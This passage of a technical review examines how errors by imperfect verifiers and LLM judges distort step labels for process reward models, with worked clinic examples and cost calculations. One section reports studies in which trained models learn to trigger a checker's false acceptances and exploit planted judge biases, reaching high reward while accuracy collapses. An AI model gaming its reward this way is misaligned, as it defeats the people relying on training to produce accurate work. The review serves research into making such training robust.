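
- dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every quantity on the right except J is positive or zero. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. The size of J affects only how fast this happens, which is why Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not the outcome. The equation implies that a model that never produces a good answer to a problem (p = 1) will never learn to, however good the grader is.

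To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python programming problems and flipped some of the grades at random. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the equation predicts.

The results supported the prediction about speed less well. According to Gupta and Joshi, the runs with J = 0.3 ended at 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and at 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean grades, so equal values of J did not give equal results. Training lasted only two passes through the data, too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

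El Mansouri and colleagues give a reason to think they often wouldn't. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Noise weakens the reward by the factor J but leaves the penalty at full strength, so the two balance sooner. The team proves that, with a fixed penalty, training under noise settles at a strictly lower accuracy than training with clean grades, though still above the starting model's as long as J is positive. This doesn't contradict the result from the simplified equation, which has no penalty. The result with the penalty seems more relevant to practical training.

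The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several small models on the MATH competition problems with synthetic errors:

| Model | Clean grades | f = 0.1, r = 0.2 (J = 0.7) | f = 0.3, r = 0.4 (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At the same J of 0.3, one model lost almost no accuracy and the other lost more than half. The training setup may explain some of this, because it left out the usual cap on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the cap in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six points. They also describe another team's runs, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the grades flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean grades. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped,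 even though J was still 0.4.

J also failed to predict which of the two real verifiers would give better training results. AceMath has the higher J, so under constant error rates, training with it should work better. But without any correction, El Mansouri and colleagues got worse results with AceMath than with the Llama verifier in all three of their comparisons on GSM8K. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with the Llama verifier. The gaps for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were 1.7 and 4.1 points under two versions of GRPO. I suspect the verifiers' errors on answers written by the model being trained differed from their errors on the altered answers in the calibration set.

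Cai and colleagues also trained models directly on a judge's verdicts. Across six mathematics test sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 25.2% to 29.6%, compared with 41.1% after training with a rule-based checker. The average for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 12.6% to 8.7%. If the judge was the one whose J on MATH-500 was close to zero, the theory predicted no change.

### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

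Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) gave their paper a more optimistic title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a whole group of answers with some probability, which makes f and r equal. They evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems with error-free tests.

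The model scored 0.890 with clean rewards and stayed within one point of that score when 20% or fewer of the groups were inverted. It lost 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much more at 40% and above. The confidence intervals are wide. With 20% inverted, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so, as the paper acknowledges, the results don't establish a safe threshold.

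The type of noise probably accounts for much of this tolerance. Inverting every grade in a group exactly reverses the reward that each answer earns relative to the others. If that happens with probability p, the average relative reward still has the right sign but is scaled by 1 − 2p. Errors in individual grades distort the comparisons within the group, and they lowered scores more. At a 10% error rate, the best score in training was 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when individual answers flipped, and 0.854 when individual test results flipped, compared with 0.900 without noise. J was 0.8 in all three noisy cases, but the last two scores come from only two training runs each.

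Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judges differ in both how often they err and what kinds of errors they make, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Still, it suggests that whether an imperfect verifier is good enough depends a lot on the verifier.

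I don't think this tolerance carries over to step labels, for two reasons. First, subtracting the group average in reinforcement learning removes f, whereas a soft label keeps f and a hard label turns it into false positives. A false-acceptance rate of 20% would be tolerable in most of these training runs, but at K = 8 it gives 83% of hopeless steps a positive hard label. Second, Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, so mistakes on different passes could cancel out. A pipeline that labels steps usually grades the rollouts once and stores the results, so the process reward model trains on the same mistaken labels in every pass through the data.

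## When the judge's errors depend on the step

If the judge's error rates are the same at every step, the labels rank the steps correctly as long as J is positive. Real error rates vary with the text the judge reads, which can change the ranking. The formula a = (1 − r) × q + f × (1 − q) still holds, but f and r can differ from step to step.

### A persuasive error in the clinic answer

The false-acceptance rate f can change from step to step even if the judge doesn't, because f is an average over bad endings and different prefixes lead to different bad endings. Before step 3 of the clinic answer, rollouts fail in many ways, such as ignoring the cost of the booking software or contradicting themselves. After step 3, nearly all the bad rollouts fail by relying on the misread survey figure.

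Suppose the misreading is persuasive because 8% looks plausible and the argument built on it is fluent. The judge then approves 70% of the bad endings that contain it, but only 15% of other bad endings. If one in eleven bad endings from step 2 contains the misreading, f is 0.20 at that step. If every bad ending from step 3 onwards contains it, f rises to 0.70. The approval rate at step 3 is then 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.75.

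| Step | True success rate q | f | Approval rate a | Chance of a positive majority label (K = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.655 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 87% |

Step 3 now ties with step 4 for the highest approval rate of the five steps, although the true success rate collapsed at step 3. The misreading is still in the text at steps 4 and 5, so all three flawed prefixes rank above both sound ones. Labels based on the change in the rate do no better, because the rate after step 3 is 1.15 times the rate before it and the misreading counts as an improvement.

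A less persuasive error can also do harm. With many rollouts, the majority label at step 3 turns positive once f passes 0.37, and step 3 scores higher than step 2 once f passes 0.57. Below those values, the label still falls at step 3, but by less than it should.

False rejections can cause the opposite mistake. If step 2 used a sound but unfamiliar way to estimate staff time, and the judge rejected 40% of the good endings that followed, the approval rate from that step would be 0.46, and the majority label would usually be negative even though the step was good.

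Knowing the judge's average error rates doesn't help much. Inverting the formula at step 3 with f = 0.20 and r = 0.10 gives an estimated success rate of 0.79, which is further from the true 0.25 than the raw approval rate. Cai and colleagues, whose correction for noisy grades assumes constant error rates, acknowledge that errors can depend on content and that their method then leaves some bias.

### Why more rollouts don't remove the error

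Any text in step 3 that misleads the judge appears in every rollout from that step, so a larger K only brings the soft label closer to 0.75. The majority label is then also more likely to be wrong, because its chance of being positive at step 3 rises from 89% with eight rollouts to over 99% with 32.

Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household, whose answers tend to resemble one another. Let c be the correlation between the judge's errors on two rollouts from the same prefix. Averaging K independent errors would cut their variance to 1/K of its original size. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

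- design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × c
- effective number of rollouts = K / (1 + (K − 1) × c)

With K = 8 and c = 0.53, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so eight rollouts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Sixty-four rollouts are equivalent to only 1.86, and the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/c, or about 1.89, however many rollouts are used. The share of the variance that remains after averaging is c + (1 − c)/K, and only the second term shrinks as K grows.

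The bias at step 3 is one case of this problem. At any single step, the judge's bias is a fixed amount. It differs from prefix to prefix, and c is the share of the variance in the judge's errors that comes from those differences. The calculation covers only the judge's errors. Randomness in the completer's output, which determines how many of the eight rollouts are in fact good, still averages out as usual.

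The value 0.53 comes from a different setting and is only illustrative here. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and graded them with rule-based checkers. The correlation was about zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This makes sense because eight answers to one problem usually share a form, and a checker that mishandles that form will probably mishandle all eight.

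Part of the 0.53 may reflect shared difficulty. If a checker errs often on some problems and rarely on others, its errors within each group of eight will look correlated even if they are independent for any given problem. Xin acknowledges this but doesn't try to separate the two sources of correlation. The calculation also uses the checkers' verdicts rather than the human labels the study collected for 5,556 answers, so it is unclear how well it isolates the checkers' mistakes. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for a language model judge grading rollouts from one prefix of an essay or a plan.

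Correlated errors harm step labels more than they harm reinforcement learning with GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes any leniency the judge applies equally to all eight answers, while a soft label keeps it.

### Adding judges instead of rollouts

If one judge accepts the misreading, a pipeline could instead take a majority vote of several judges. This works well if the judges err independently and each is usually right. Nine independent judges who each approve 20% of bad outputs would, as a majority, approve only 2% of them. If each approves 70%, the majority approves 90%. So even a panel of independent judges makes the label at step 3 worse, unless some of them detect the error.

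The errors of judges on real panels are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula, with judges in place of rollouts, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

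All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel as a whole was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (A user can't know which judge is best without labeled data, so this comparison is a little unfair to panels.)

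Kohli's study deals with shared difficulty better than Xin's. Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges with the real judges' error rates on easy, medium and hard items, measuring difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap. Splitting difficulty into ten levels raised the share to 13.5%. Most of the correlation between the judges' errors therefore seems to have causes other than shared difficulty.

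These items are single sentences chosen to include many on which people disagree, so they are very different from a finished recommendation to a clinic manager. But the result was almost the same, about two effective votes, when judges chose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less correlation among open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download. It estimates that ten such judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed fully explains the shared errors. Choosing judges from different companies probably helps somewhat, but a panel can't supply nine separate opinions about a persuasive step.

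### Hard problems and strong writers

The clearest evidence that f and r vary with the material comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues' *Variation in Verification* (2025). They used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to write answers and to judge them, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges saw no reference answers, but every problem had a known answer, so the researchers could count each judge's errors.

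False rejections were concentrated on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report false rejections of 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues explain that a judge tends to work out its own answer and compare, and on a hard problem its own answer is often wrong. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. The rest are unexplained, although the team used another language model to find the mistakes and it may have missed some.

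A difference of that size can reverse the ranking of steps from different problems. Suppose that f is 0.20 on both a hard and an easy problem, which is reasonable because ordinary judges' ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent relation to difficulty. A step with a success rate of 0.80 on the hard problem then gets an approval rate of 0.45, while a step with a success rate of 0.40 on the easy problem gets 0.52. A process reward model trained on both would learn to score the second step higher, and would partly be learning which problems the judge can solve.

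Within one solution, the problem is the same at every step, so its difficulty affects the labels more evenly. Difficulty can still matter if a step changes what the judge has to check. For example, if a research plan turns to an unusual method, the plan may be harder to assess from that point on, which would raise r even if the method was a sound choice.

On hard mathematics problems, those the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 even with better judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, and J is twice that minus one, so J levelled off at around 0.30. On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, so J was negative. A judge that consistently arrives at the wrong option rejects right answers and approves wrong answers that match its own. Zhou and colleagues attribute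 this to the small number of options and did not see it in mathematics. But a clinic manager's question also has only two main answers, for and against, and a judge that misread the survey would favor rollouts that share its mistake.

False acceptances depended more on which model wrote the answer. On mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the judge never rejected a right answer, J would be only 0.68 with Llama and 0.17 with Qwen3. A step that cut the true success rate by 0.40 would then lower the approval rate by at most 0.27 with Llama as completer and 0.07 with Qwen3, which eight rollouts could not reliably detect.

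The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer, so this was not simply because strong models were wrong on different problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves or making arithmetic mistakes. Stronger models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, as the clinic answer does after step 3. The same trend appeared for nearly all the judges and, less steeply, for two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

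The f of 0.70 in the clinic example isn't extreme by these standards. But the measurements compare problems and writers. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kohli graded rollouts from several prefixes of the same answer, so the claim that f jumps at particular steps is an inference from what makes judges err elsewhere.

In a pipeline that keeps updating the completer, a judge that tested well on an early version may be almost useless on a later one. A better completer repairs more wrong steps, which already makes their success rates look more like those of sound steps, and its remaining failures are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi treat this decline as a hypothesis for judges that have a reference answer, because their main evidence is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that gave the judges no reference answer and involved no training. They also report some evidence from training, a study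 by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues in which a judge graded medical tasks against a rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend, which suggests that keeping the judge well ahead of the completer limits the problem.

### A judge from the completer's own family

The judge and the completer are often the same model, or two models from the same developer, so a preference for familiar text could also distort the labels. This preference is hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may score its own answers above other models' answers because it is biased or because its answers are better.

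Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families chose between pairs of responses to 194 prompts, and no judge saw its own writing. Each judge favored its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for human ratings of quality did not reduce the effect. The judges found each token of same-family text about twice as probable as a token of other text, and accounting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%. The team doesn't claim that this predictability causes the preference.

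These judges were not very steady, since they reversed 55.4% of their choices when the two responses swapped places. Evidence from other settings is mixed:

- In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges ranked the same answers. This average includes the exact model that wrote each answer, so it can't separate family preference from self-preference.
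- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers after controls for quality. Older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference at all once it had removed the effects of question difficulty and real differences in quality.

A preference of a few points looks too small to reverse the order in the clinic example, where f has to rise by 0.37 before step 3 overtakes step 2. However, a choice between two responses doesn't translate directly into an approval rate. If the preference applied equally to every rollout, it would raise all five approval rates together and leave their order unchanged. It would matter more in a dataset that mixes rollouts from several completers, because steps completed by the judge's own family would get higher labels.

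A judge that shares the completer's mistakes is a bigger worry than one that shares its taste. If the completer wrote 8% because the survey's layout led it to misread a table, a judge built on the same model could misread the table the same way. A judge from another model family might avoid that mistake, though the correlations in Kohli's panel suggest that different models often make the same mistakes.

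### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Everything so far concerns fixed labels. When the labels are used to train a model, that model can change the judge's error rates by changing what it writes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of decimal numbers, for which they had an exact checker. They deliberately added errors to the checker's grades and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on the altered grades. Some errors were random, and others were systematic, meaning they depended on the output, so a model could learn to produce or avoid them.

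Random errors delayed learning but, at moderate rates, did not change final accuracy much. False rejections tied to one way of formatting the answer had a similar effect, because the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. False acceptances that a model could cause did lasting damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, f rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Almost every output then earned the full reward, which left nothing to learn from, and accuracy plateaued.

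Two other checkers each approved any output that contained a particular trigger unrelated to the sum. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy plateaued at 64.3% with one trigger, which was compatible with doing the arithmetic properly, compared with 85.6% with error-free grades. The other trigger went with a style of writing that led to invented answers. The model earned a reward each time it wrote that way, while correct work without the trigger gained no advantage, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

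The checker's initial error rate, f, did not predict these outcomes. Collapse could occur even when the initial f was very low, and in one comparison a lopsided error pattern led to collapse while a more frequent pattern led only to a plateau. The outcome depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the untrained model already produced it. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. J is a weak guide in this case because it uses the f measured on the model's outputs before training.

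The task is simple, the models are small and the researchers planted the errors, but Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across the 58 studies in their survey. They conclude that the structure of the errors determines whether training is delayed, stalls or collapses, and that the error rate affects how much is lost in each case. According to the survey, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in a judge, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

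A language model judge can approve an output because of superficial features unrelated to its quality. A persuasive mistake like the one in step 3 is harder to deal with because it looks like ordinary good work.

With step labels, the judge's errors pass through the process reward model before they reach the model in training, and this widens the difference between random and systematic errors. Random errors in individual labels largely cancel when a process reward model trains on many similar steps, but it learns systematic errors because they follow a pattern. If confident misreadings of a source tend to get labels of 0.75 and careful readings 0.655, the process reward model will give higher scores to confident misreadings that the judge never saw.

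Reinforcement learning against that scorer then rewards the model for writing such steps. Process reward models can be exploited in this way even when their labels don't come from a fallible judge. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Tiwari and colleagues in which 43% of the reward a model had gained by training against a process reward model disappeared when its responses were rephrased.

The size of this effect depends on whether the pipeline labels new steps during training. If it labels once and then freezes the scorer, the model can exploit only the scorer's existing mistakes. If the judge also grades rollouts from the updated model, those rollouts contain more of the steps it wrongly approved before, so f rises on average and the next scorer is trained on worse labels.

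## How many rollouts and judge calls a label needs

More rollouts and more judge calls both cost money, and they reduce different parts of a label's error. Neither removes the judge's bias at a given step.

### Three parts of a soft label's error

A judge that reads the same clinic recommendation twice may approve it once and reject it once. Each rollout therefore has its own approval probability, the share of repeated calls in which the judge would approve it. Let σ_R² be the variance of that probability between rollouts from one prefix, and σ_J² the variance between repeated verdicts on one rollout, averaged over the rollouts. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two add up to a × (1 − a). If a pipeline samples K rollouts, has the judge grade each one m times and averages all the verdicts, then:

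- expected squared error of the soft label = (a − q)² + σ_R² / K + σ_J² / (K × m)

Extra rollouts shrink both variance terms, and extra judge calls shrink only the last one. The bias, a − q, stays the same.

If the clinic judge's error rates are constant, its approval rate at step 3 is 0.375, while the success rate is 0.25. The squared bias is 0.0156, and eight rollouts with one verdict each add a variance of 0.234 / 8 = 0.029. Beyond 15 rollouts, the squared bias is larger than the variance. If the judge accepts the misreading and its false-approval rate a rises to 0.75, the squared bias is 0.25, more than ten times the variance from eight rollouts.

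The split of the 0.234 between σ_R² and σ_J² depends on the judge. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, σ_J² is zero and repeated calls add no information. If its errors are independent from call to call, σ_R² is about 0.09 and σ_J² about 0.14. A majority vote of five calls per rollout would then lower f from 0.20 to 0.06 and r from 0.10 to 0.01, removing most of the bias and noise.

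Real judges seem to repeat many of their mistakes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded student essays at least three times each. One or two calls per essay were enough to make a judge's scores reproducible. But the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and on four of five essay sets, averaging repeated calls did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained human.

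Measurements of judges' repeatability vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists test–retest scores of 0.84 to 0.99 for a dozen judges, where 1 means identical verdicts and 0 means chance-level agreement. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on MT-Bench, which both papers use, scored 0.563 and gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needs 11 calls on average to match the verdict of 50 calls with 95% probability.

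Sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's word choices are, may explain part of the spread. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowered it from 1 to 0 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 judge that chose between two responses. Disagreement due to repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but disagreement due to prompt wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. A pipeline that uses one prompt at temperature 0 will look very consistent, but that prompt's quirks become part of the bias. If a pipeline makes several calls, spreading them over different wordings is probably better than repeating one.

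### Rollouts needed to tell two steps apart

Suppose a label has to show that step 2 is better than step 3. A reasonable target is a gap between their approval rates of two standard errors, at which the better step gets the higher soft label about 98% of the time. With K rollouts per step and one verdict per rollout, the target requires:

- K = 4 × [a₂(1 − a₂) + a₃(1 − a₃)] / (a₂ − a₃)²

With a perfect checker, the rates are 0.65 and 0.25, so K = 4 × 0.415 / 0.16, or about 11 rollouts per step. With the clinic judge, the rates are 0.655 and 0.375, so K = 4 × 0.460 / 0.078, or about 24. At the usual eight rollouts, the gap between the rates is 1.8 standard errors with the checker and 1.2 with the judge.

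The table repeats the calculation for steps 1 and 2, whose success rates differ by only 0.05, and for the two verifiers that El Mansouri and colleagues measured. The calculation assumes that each grader's error rates are the same at every step.

| Grader | J | Step 2 against step 3 | Step 1 against step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 1 | 11 | about 750 |
| Clinic judge | 0.70 | 24 | about 1,500 |
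| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 28 | about 2,200 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 56 | about 3,800 |

The judge's errors shrink every gap between steps to J times its true size, so the squared gap in the denominator shrinks to J² times its true value. The numerator hardly changes, because a(1 − a) stays between 0.21 and 0.25 for any rate from 0.3 to 0.7. The number of rollouts a label needs therefore grows roughly as 1/J². Compared with a perfect judge, a label needs about 2 times as many rollouts at J = 0.70 and about 11 times as many at J = 0.30, the level Zhou and colleagues found on hard mathematics problems.

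The rule overestimates the number of rollouts needed when a judge approves or rejects nearly everything. For a judge with f = 0.83 and no false rejections (J = 0.17), the rule gives about 360 rollouts to separate steps 2 and 3. The full formula gives 145, because verdicts that are almost all approvals vary less.

Few pipelines need this much precision on a single label. Chance errors largely cancel in training, so it is usually better to use a fixed budget for a few rollouts on each of many steps than for many rollouts on each of a few. Running 3,000 rollouts to learn that step 2 is slightly better than step 1 would make little sense. But the sample sizes matter to anyone who uses individual labels, for example to decide which step of an agent's run to inspect.

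### When to judge a rollout more than once

Let c_R be the cost of one rollout and c_J the cost of one judge call. A budget B for one step buys K = B / (c_R + m × c_J) rollouts with m verdicts each. Substituting this into the two variance terms gives:

- variance = (σ_R² + σ_J² / m) × (c_R + m × c_J) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One is m × σ_R² × c_J, which grows with m, and the other is σ_J² × c_R / m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of calls per rollout is:

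- m = √(σ_J² c_R / (σ_R² c_J))

The budget drops out. Repeated judging pays when verdicts on the same text vary a lot and rollouts are expensive compared with judge calls.

Suppose that at step 3 the variance of 0.23 splits into σ_R² = 0.18 and σ_J² = 0.05, and that each rollout is a long agent run costing $2.00, while a judge call costs $0.05. Then m = √(0.278 × 40) = 3.3, so three calls per rollout is about right. The saving is modest: three calls reach a given precision for about 10% less money than one call does. If all the judge's mistakes were fresh accidents, the best m would be about 8 and the saving about 45%. (A judge that has to read the whole log of a long run may cost far more than $0.05, which lowers m.)

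If the completer writes a few paragraphs for $0.002 and a larger model judges them for $0.004, the cost ratio is 0.5. With the same variances, the optimal number of judge calls per rollout is m = √(0.278 × 0.5) = 0.37. Each rollout needs at least one verdict to be useful, so the best choice in practice is one call per rollout and as many rollouts as the budget allows. Making three calls per rollout would double the cost of reaching the same precision.

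Drawing several verdicts in one API call makes them cheaper, because the input is usually billed only once. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) draws eight judge completions this way and averages their scores. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) instead divides calls unevenly, giving the next one to the output whose score variance is largest relative to the number of calls it has already had. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to several judges with different prices, since the noise depends on both the judge and the text.

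These rules all need a variance estimate from a small pilot, which seems worth the money. Feng and colleagues used a set of measurement calls to choose between one verdict and a vote, and on 120 new items the chosen strategy beat the alternative by an average of 5.9 percentage points over five settings.

### Counting the calls for one solution

A solution with ten steps and a conclusion has ten prefixes, so labeling it with eight rollouts per prefix takes 80 rollouts and 80 judge calls. The judge reads more than the completer writes because it reads each finished output from the beginning, while a rollout from step 9, for example, adds only one step and the conclusion. If all parts are about equally long, the completer writes 440 parts and the judge reads 880.

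With a 20-item rubric and a separate call for each item, the same solution needs 1,600 judge calls. Raising K to 24, the number needed to tell steps 2 and 3 apart with the clinic judge, increases that to 4,800. Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions for Math-Shepherd. Labeling that many ten-step solutions with this rubric would take about 700 million calls, even at eight rollouts per step.

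Putting all 20 items into one call would bring the count back to 80 but make the answers less independent. Sunkavalli found that sub-scores produced in one call were all influenced by the judge's overall impression of the essay, and that scoring each dimension in its own call halved this effect. Asking the judge directly about each step, without rollouts, would take only ten calls, or 200 with a separate call for each rubric item.

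Rollouts are slow even without a judge. Sun and colleagues used four A100 GPUs for about 260 hours to build a dataset of 50,000 labeled steps, or about 75 GPU-seconds per step.

### Searching for the first error

Most attempts to reduce the number of rollouts and judge calls avoid rolling out from every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error in a solution. It starts with a solution whose answer is wrong and samples eight rollouts from the midpoint. If at least one reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. Each probe halves what remains, so a solution cut into 16 pieces needs four probes and 32 rollouts instead of 16 probes and 128 rollouts.

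OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. When some rollouts from a prefix succeed and others fail, it uses the failed ones to grade the prefix and also searches them as new solutions. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues produced 200,000 labels by rolling out from every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, 75 times as many. Halving the solution accounts for a factor of about four, so most of the gain probably comes from the reuse.

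Luo and colleagues used a process reward model trained on these labels to weight votes among 64 solutions that a Gemini Pro model wrote for each problem in MATH500. The weighted vote was right on 69.4% of problems, compared with 67.2% for an unweighted vote and 67.6% for a vote weighted by a model trained on PRM800K's human labels.

Binary search saves less on short solutions. Sun and colleagues located the first error in 800 wrong solutions averaging ten steps. Checking steps in order until the first failure took 5.3 checks per solution, and binary search took 3.3. Their version of binary search starts earlier in the solution when the question is hard, because errors on hard questions tend to come early. It also uses 16 to 72 rollouts per check instead of a fixed 48, depending on how many attempts the completer needs to solve the question ten times from scratch. Binary search alone cut the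 generated text by 45%, and the full method cut it by 64%.

Luo and colleagues describe the search as "assuming no false positives or negatives." A fallible judge breaks that assumption. After a single wrong probe, the search discards the half that contains the error and never goes back to it. If each probe is right 90% of the time, all four are right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time.

The clinic judge is much less reliable than that. Suppose the error is in the first of the 16 pieces and no rollout after it can succeed. The rule "at least one approval" then gives the correct answer at each probe with probability 0.17. All four probes are right in fewer than one in a thousand searches, so the search nearly always places the error too late in the solution.

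A majority rule is better but still weak. If sound prefixes have step 2's success rate and flawed ones have step 3's, a probe with eight rollouts is right 72% of the time before the error and 86% after it. The search succeeds between 27% and 55% of the time, depending on where the error is. Raising that to 90% would take about 45 rollouts per probe and a threshold halfway between the two approval rates, so the pipeline would have to know those rates. Four such probes use 180 rollouts, more than the 128 needed to run eight at every piece. Those 128 would not locate the error with the same confidence, but they would label every piece, and one wrong verdict would not affect the other labels.

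Binary search requires every prefix that ends before the error to test positive and every later prefix to test negative. More rollouts can't help if the labels break this pattern. With the persuasive misreading, the approval rate rises from 0.655 to 0.75 at step 3, so a probe there sends the search to later steps. The true success rate can also recover if a later step corrects the mistake. An essay may have no first error, only several choices that each make it a little worse.

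False rejections do extra damage in OmegaPRM because it reuses rollouts. A good rollout that the judge rejects by mistake can enter the pool as a failed solution, and the search will then locate an error that doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues' stopping rule would also fail, because with f = 0.20, a question that the completer never answers well still collects ten approvals after about 50 rollouts.

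### Positive labels with few successes

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, examined how far to trust a hard label when only a few rollouts succeeded. Their data came from an existing set of 565,000 solutions to problems with images. The solutions contain 3.17 million steps, each with a hard label from 16 rollouts.

Li and colleagues call a positive label unreliable if the step's true success rate is below some threshold. They assume that success rates across steps follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and update it with the number of successful rollouts observed for the step. The chance that a positive label is unreliable then falls steadily as that number rises. With a threshold of 0.25 and all success rates equally likely beforehand, the chance is 95% after one success in 16 rollouts, 43%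 after four and 1% after eight. Most steps in the real data have high success rates, so the chances would be lower, but they would still fall as successes increase.

They used this to choose training data. They gave a solution a high score if it contained both positive and negative steps and the positive ones had high success rates. They tested the process reward models trained on this data on VisualProcessBench, where people have marked the steps. An 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model trained on the best-scoring tenth of the data reached an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full set and 62.9 for a random tenth. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 64.6 with the best-scoring tenth, slightly below its 65.6 with the full set.

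The evidence that positive labels based on few successes are the main problem is mixed. Requiring two or three successes for a positive label lowered the InternVL score to 64.3 and 63.0, respectively. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to hard but sound steps being labeled negative. Training on the quarter of the data with the most reliable positives gave 62.8, worse than the 63.4 from a random quarter. High success counts helped only when combined with a mix of good and bad steps.

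Choosing data this way saves training time but no rollouts, because computing the score requires the rollout counts. By contrast, a random quarter of the data came within two points of the full set for both models, so a team could have skipped three quarters of the rollouts with a small loss.

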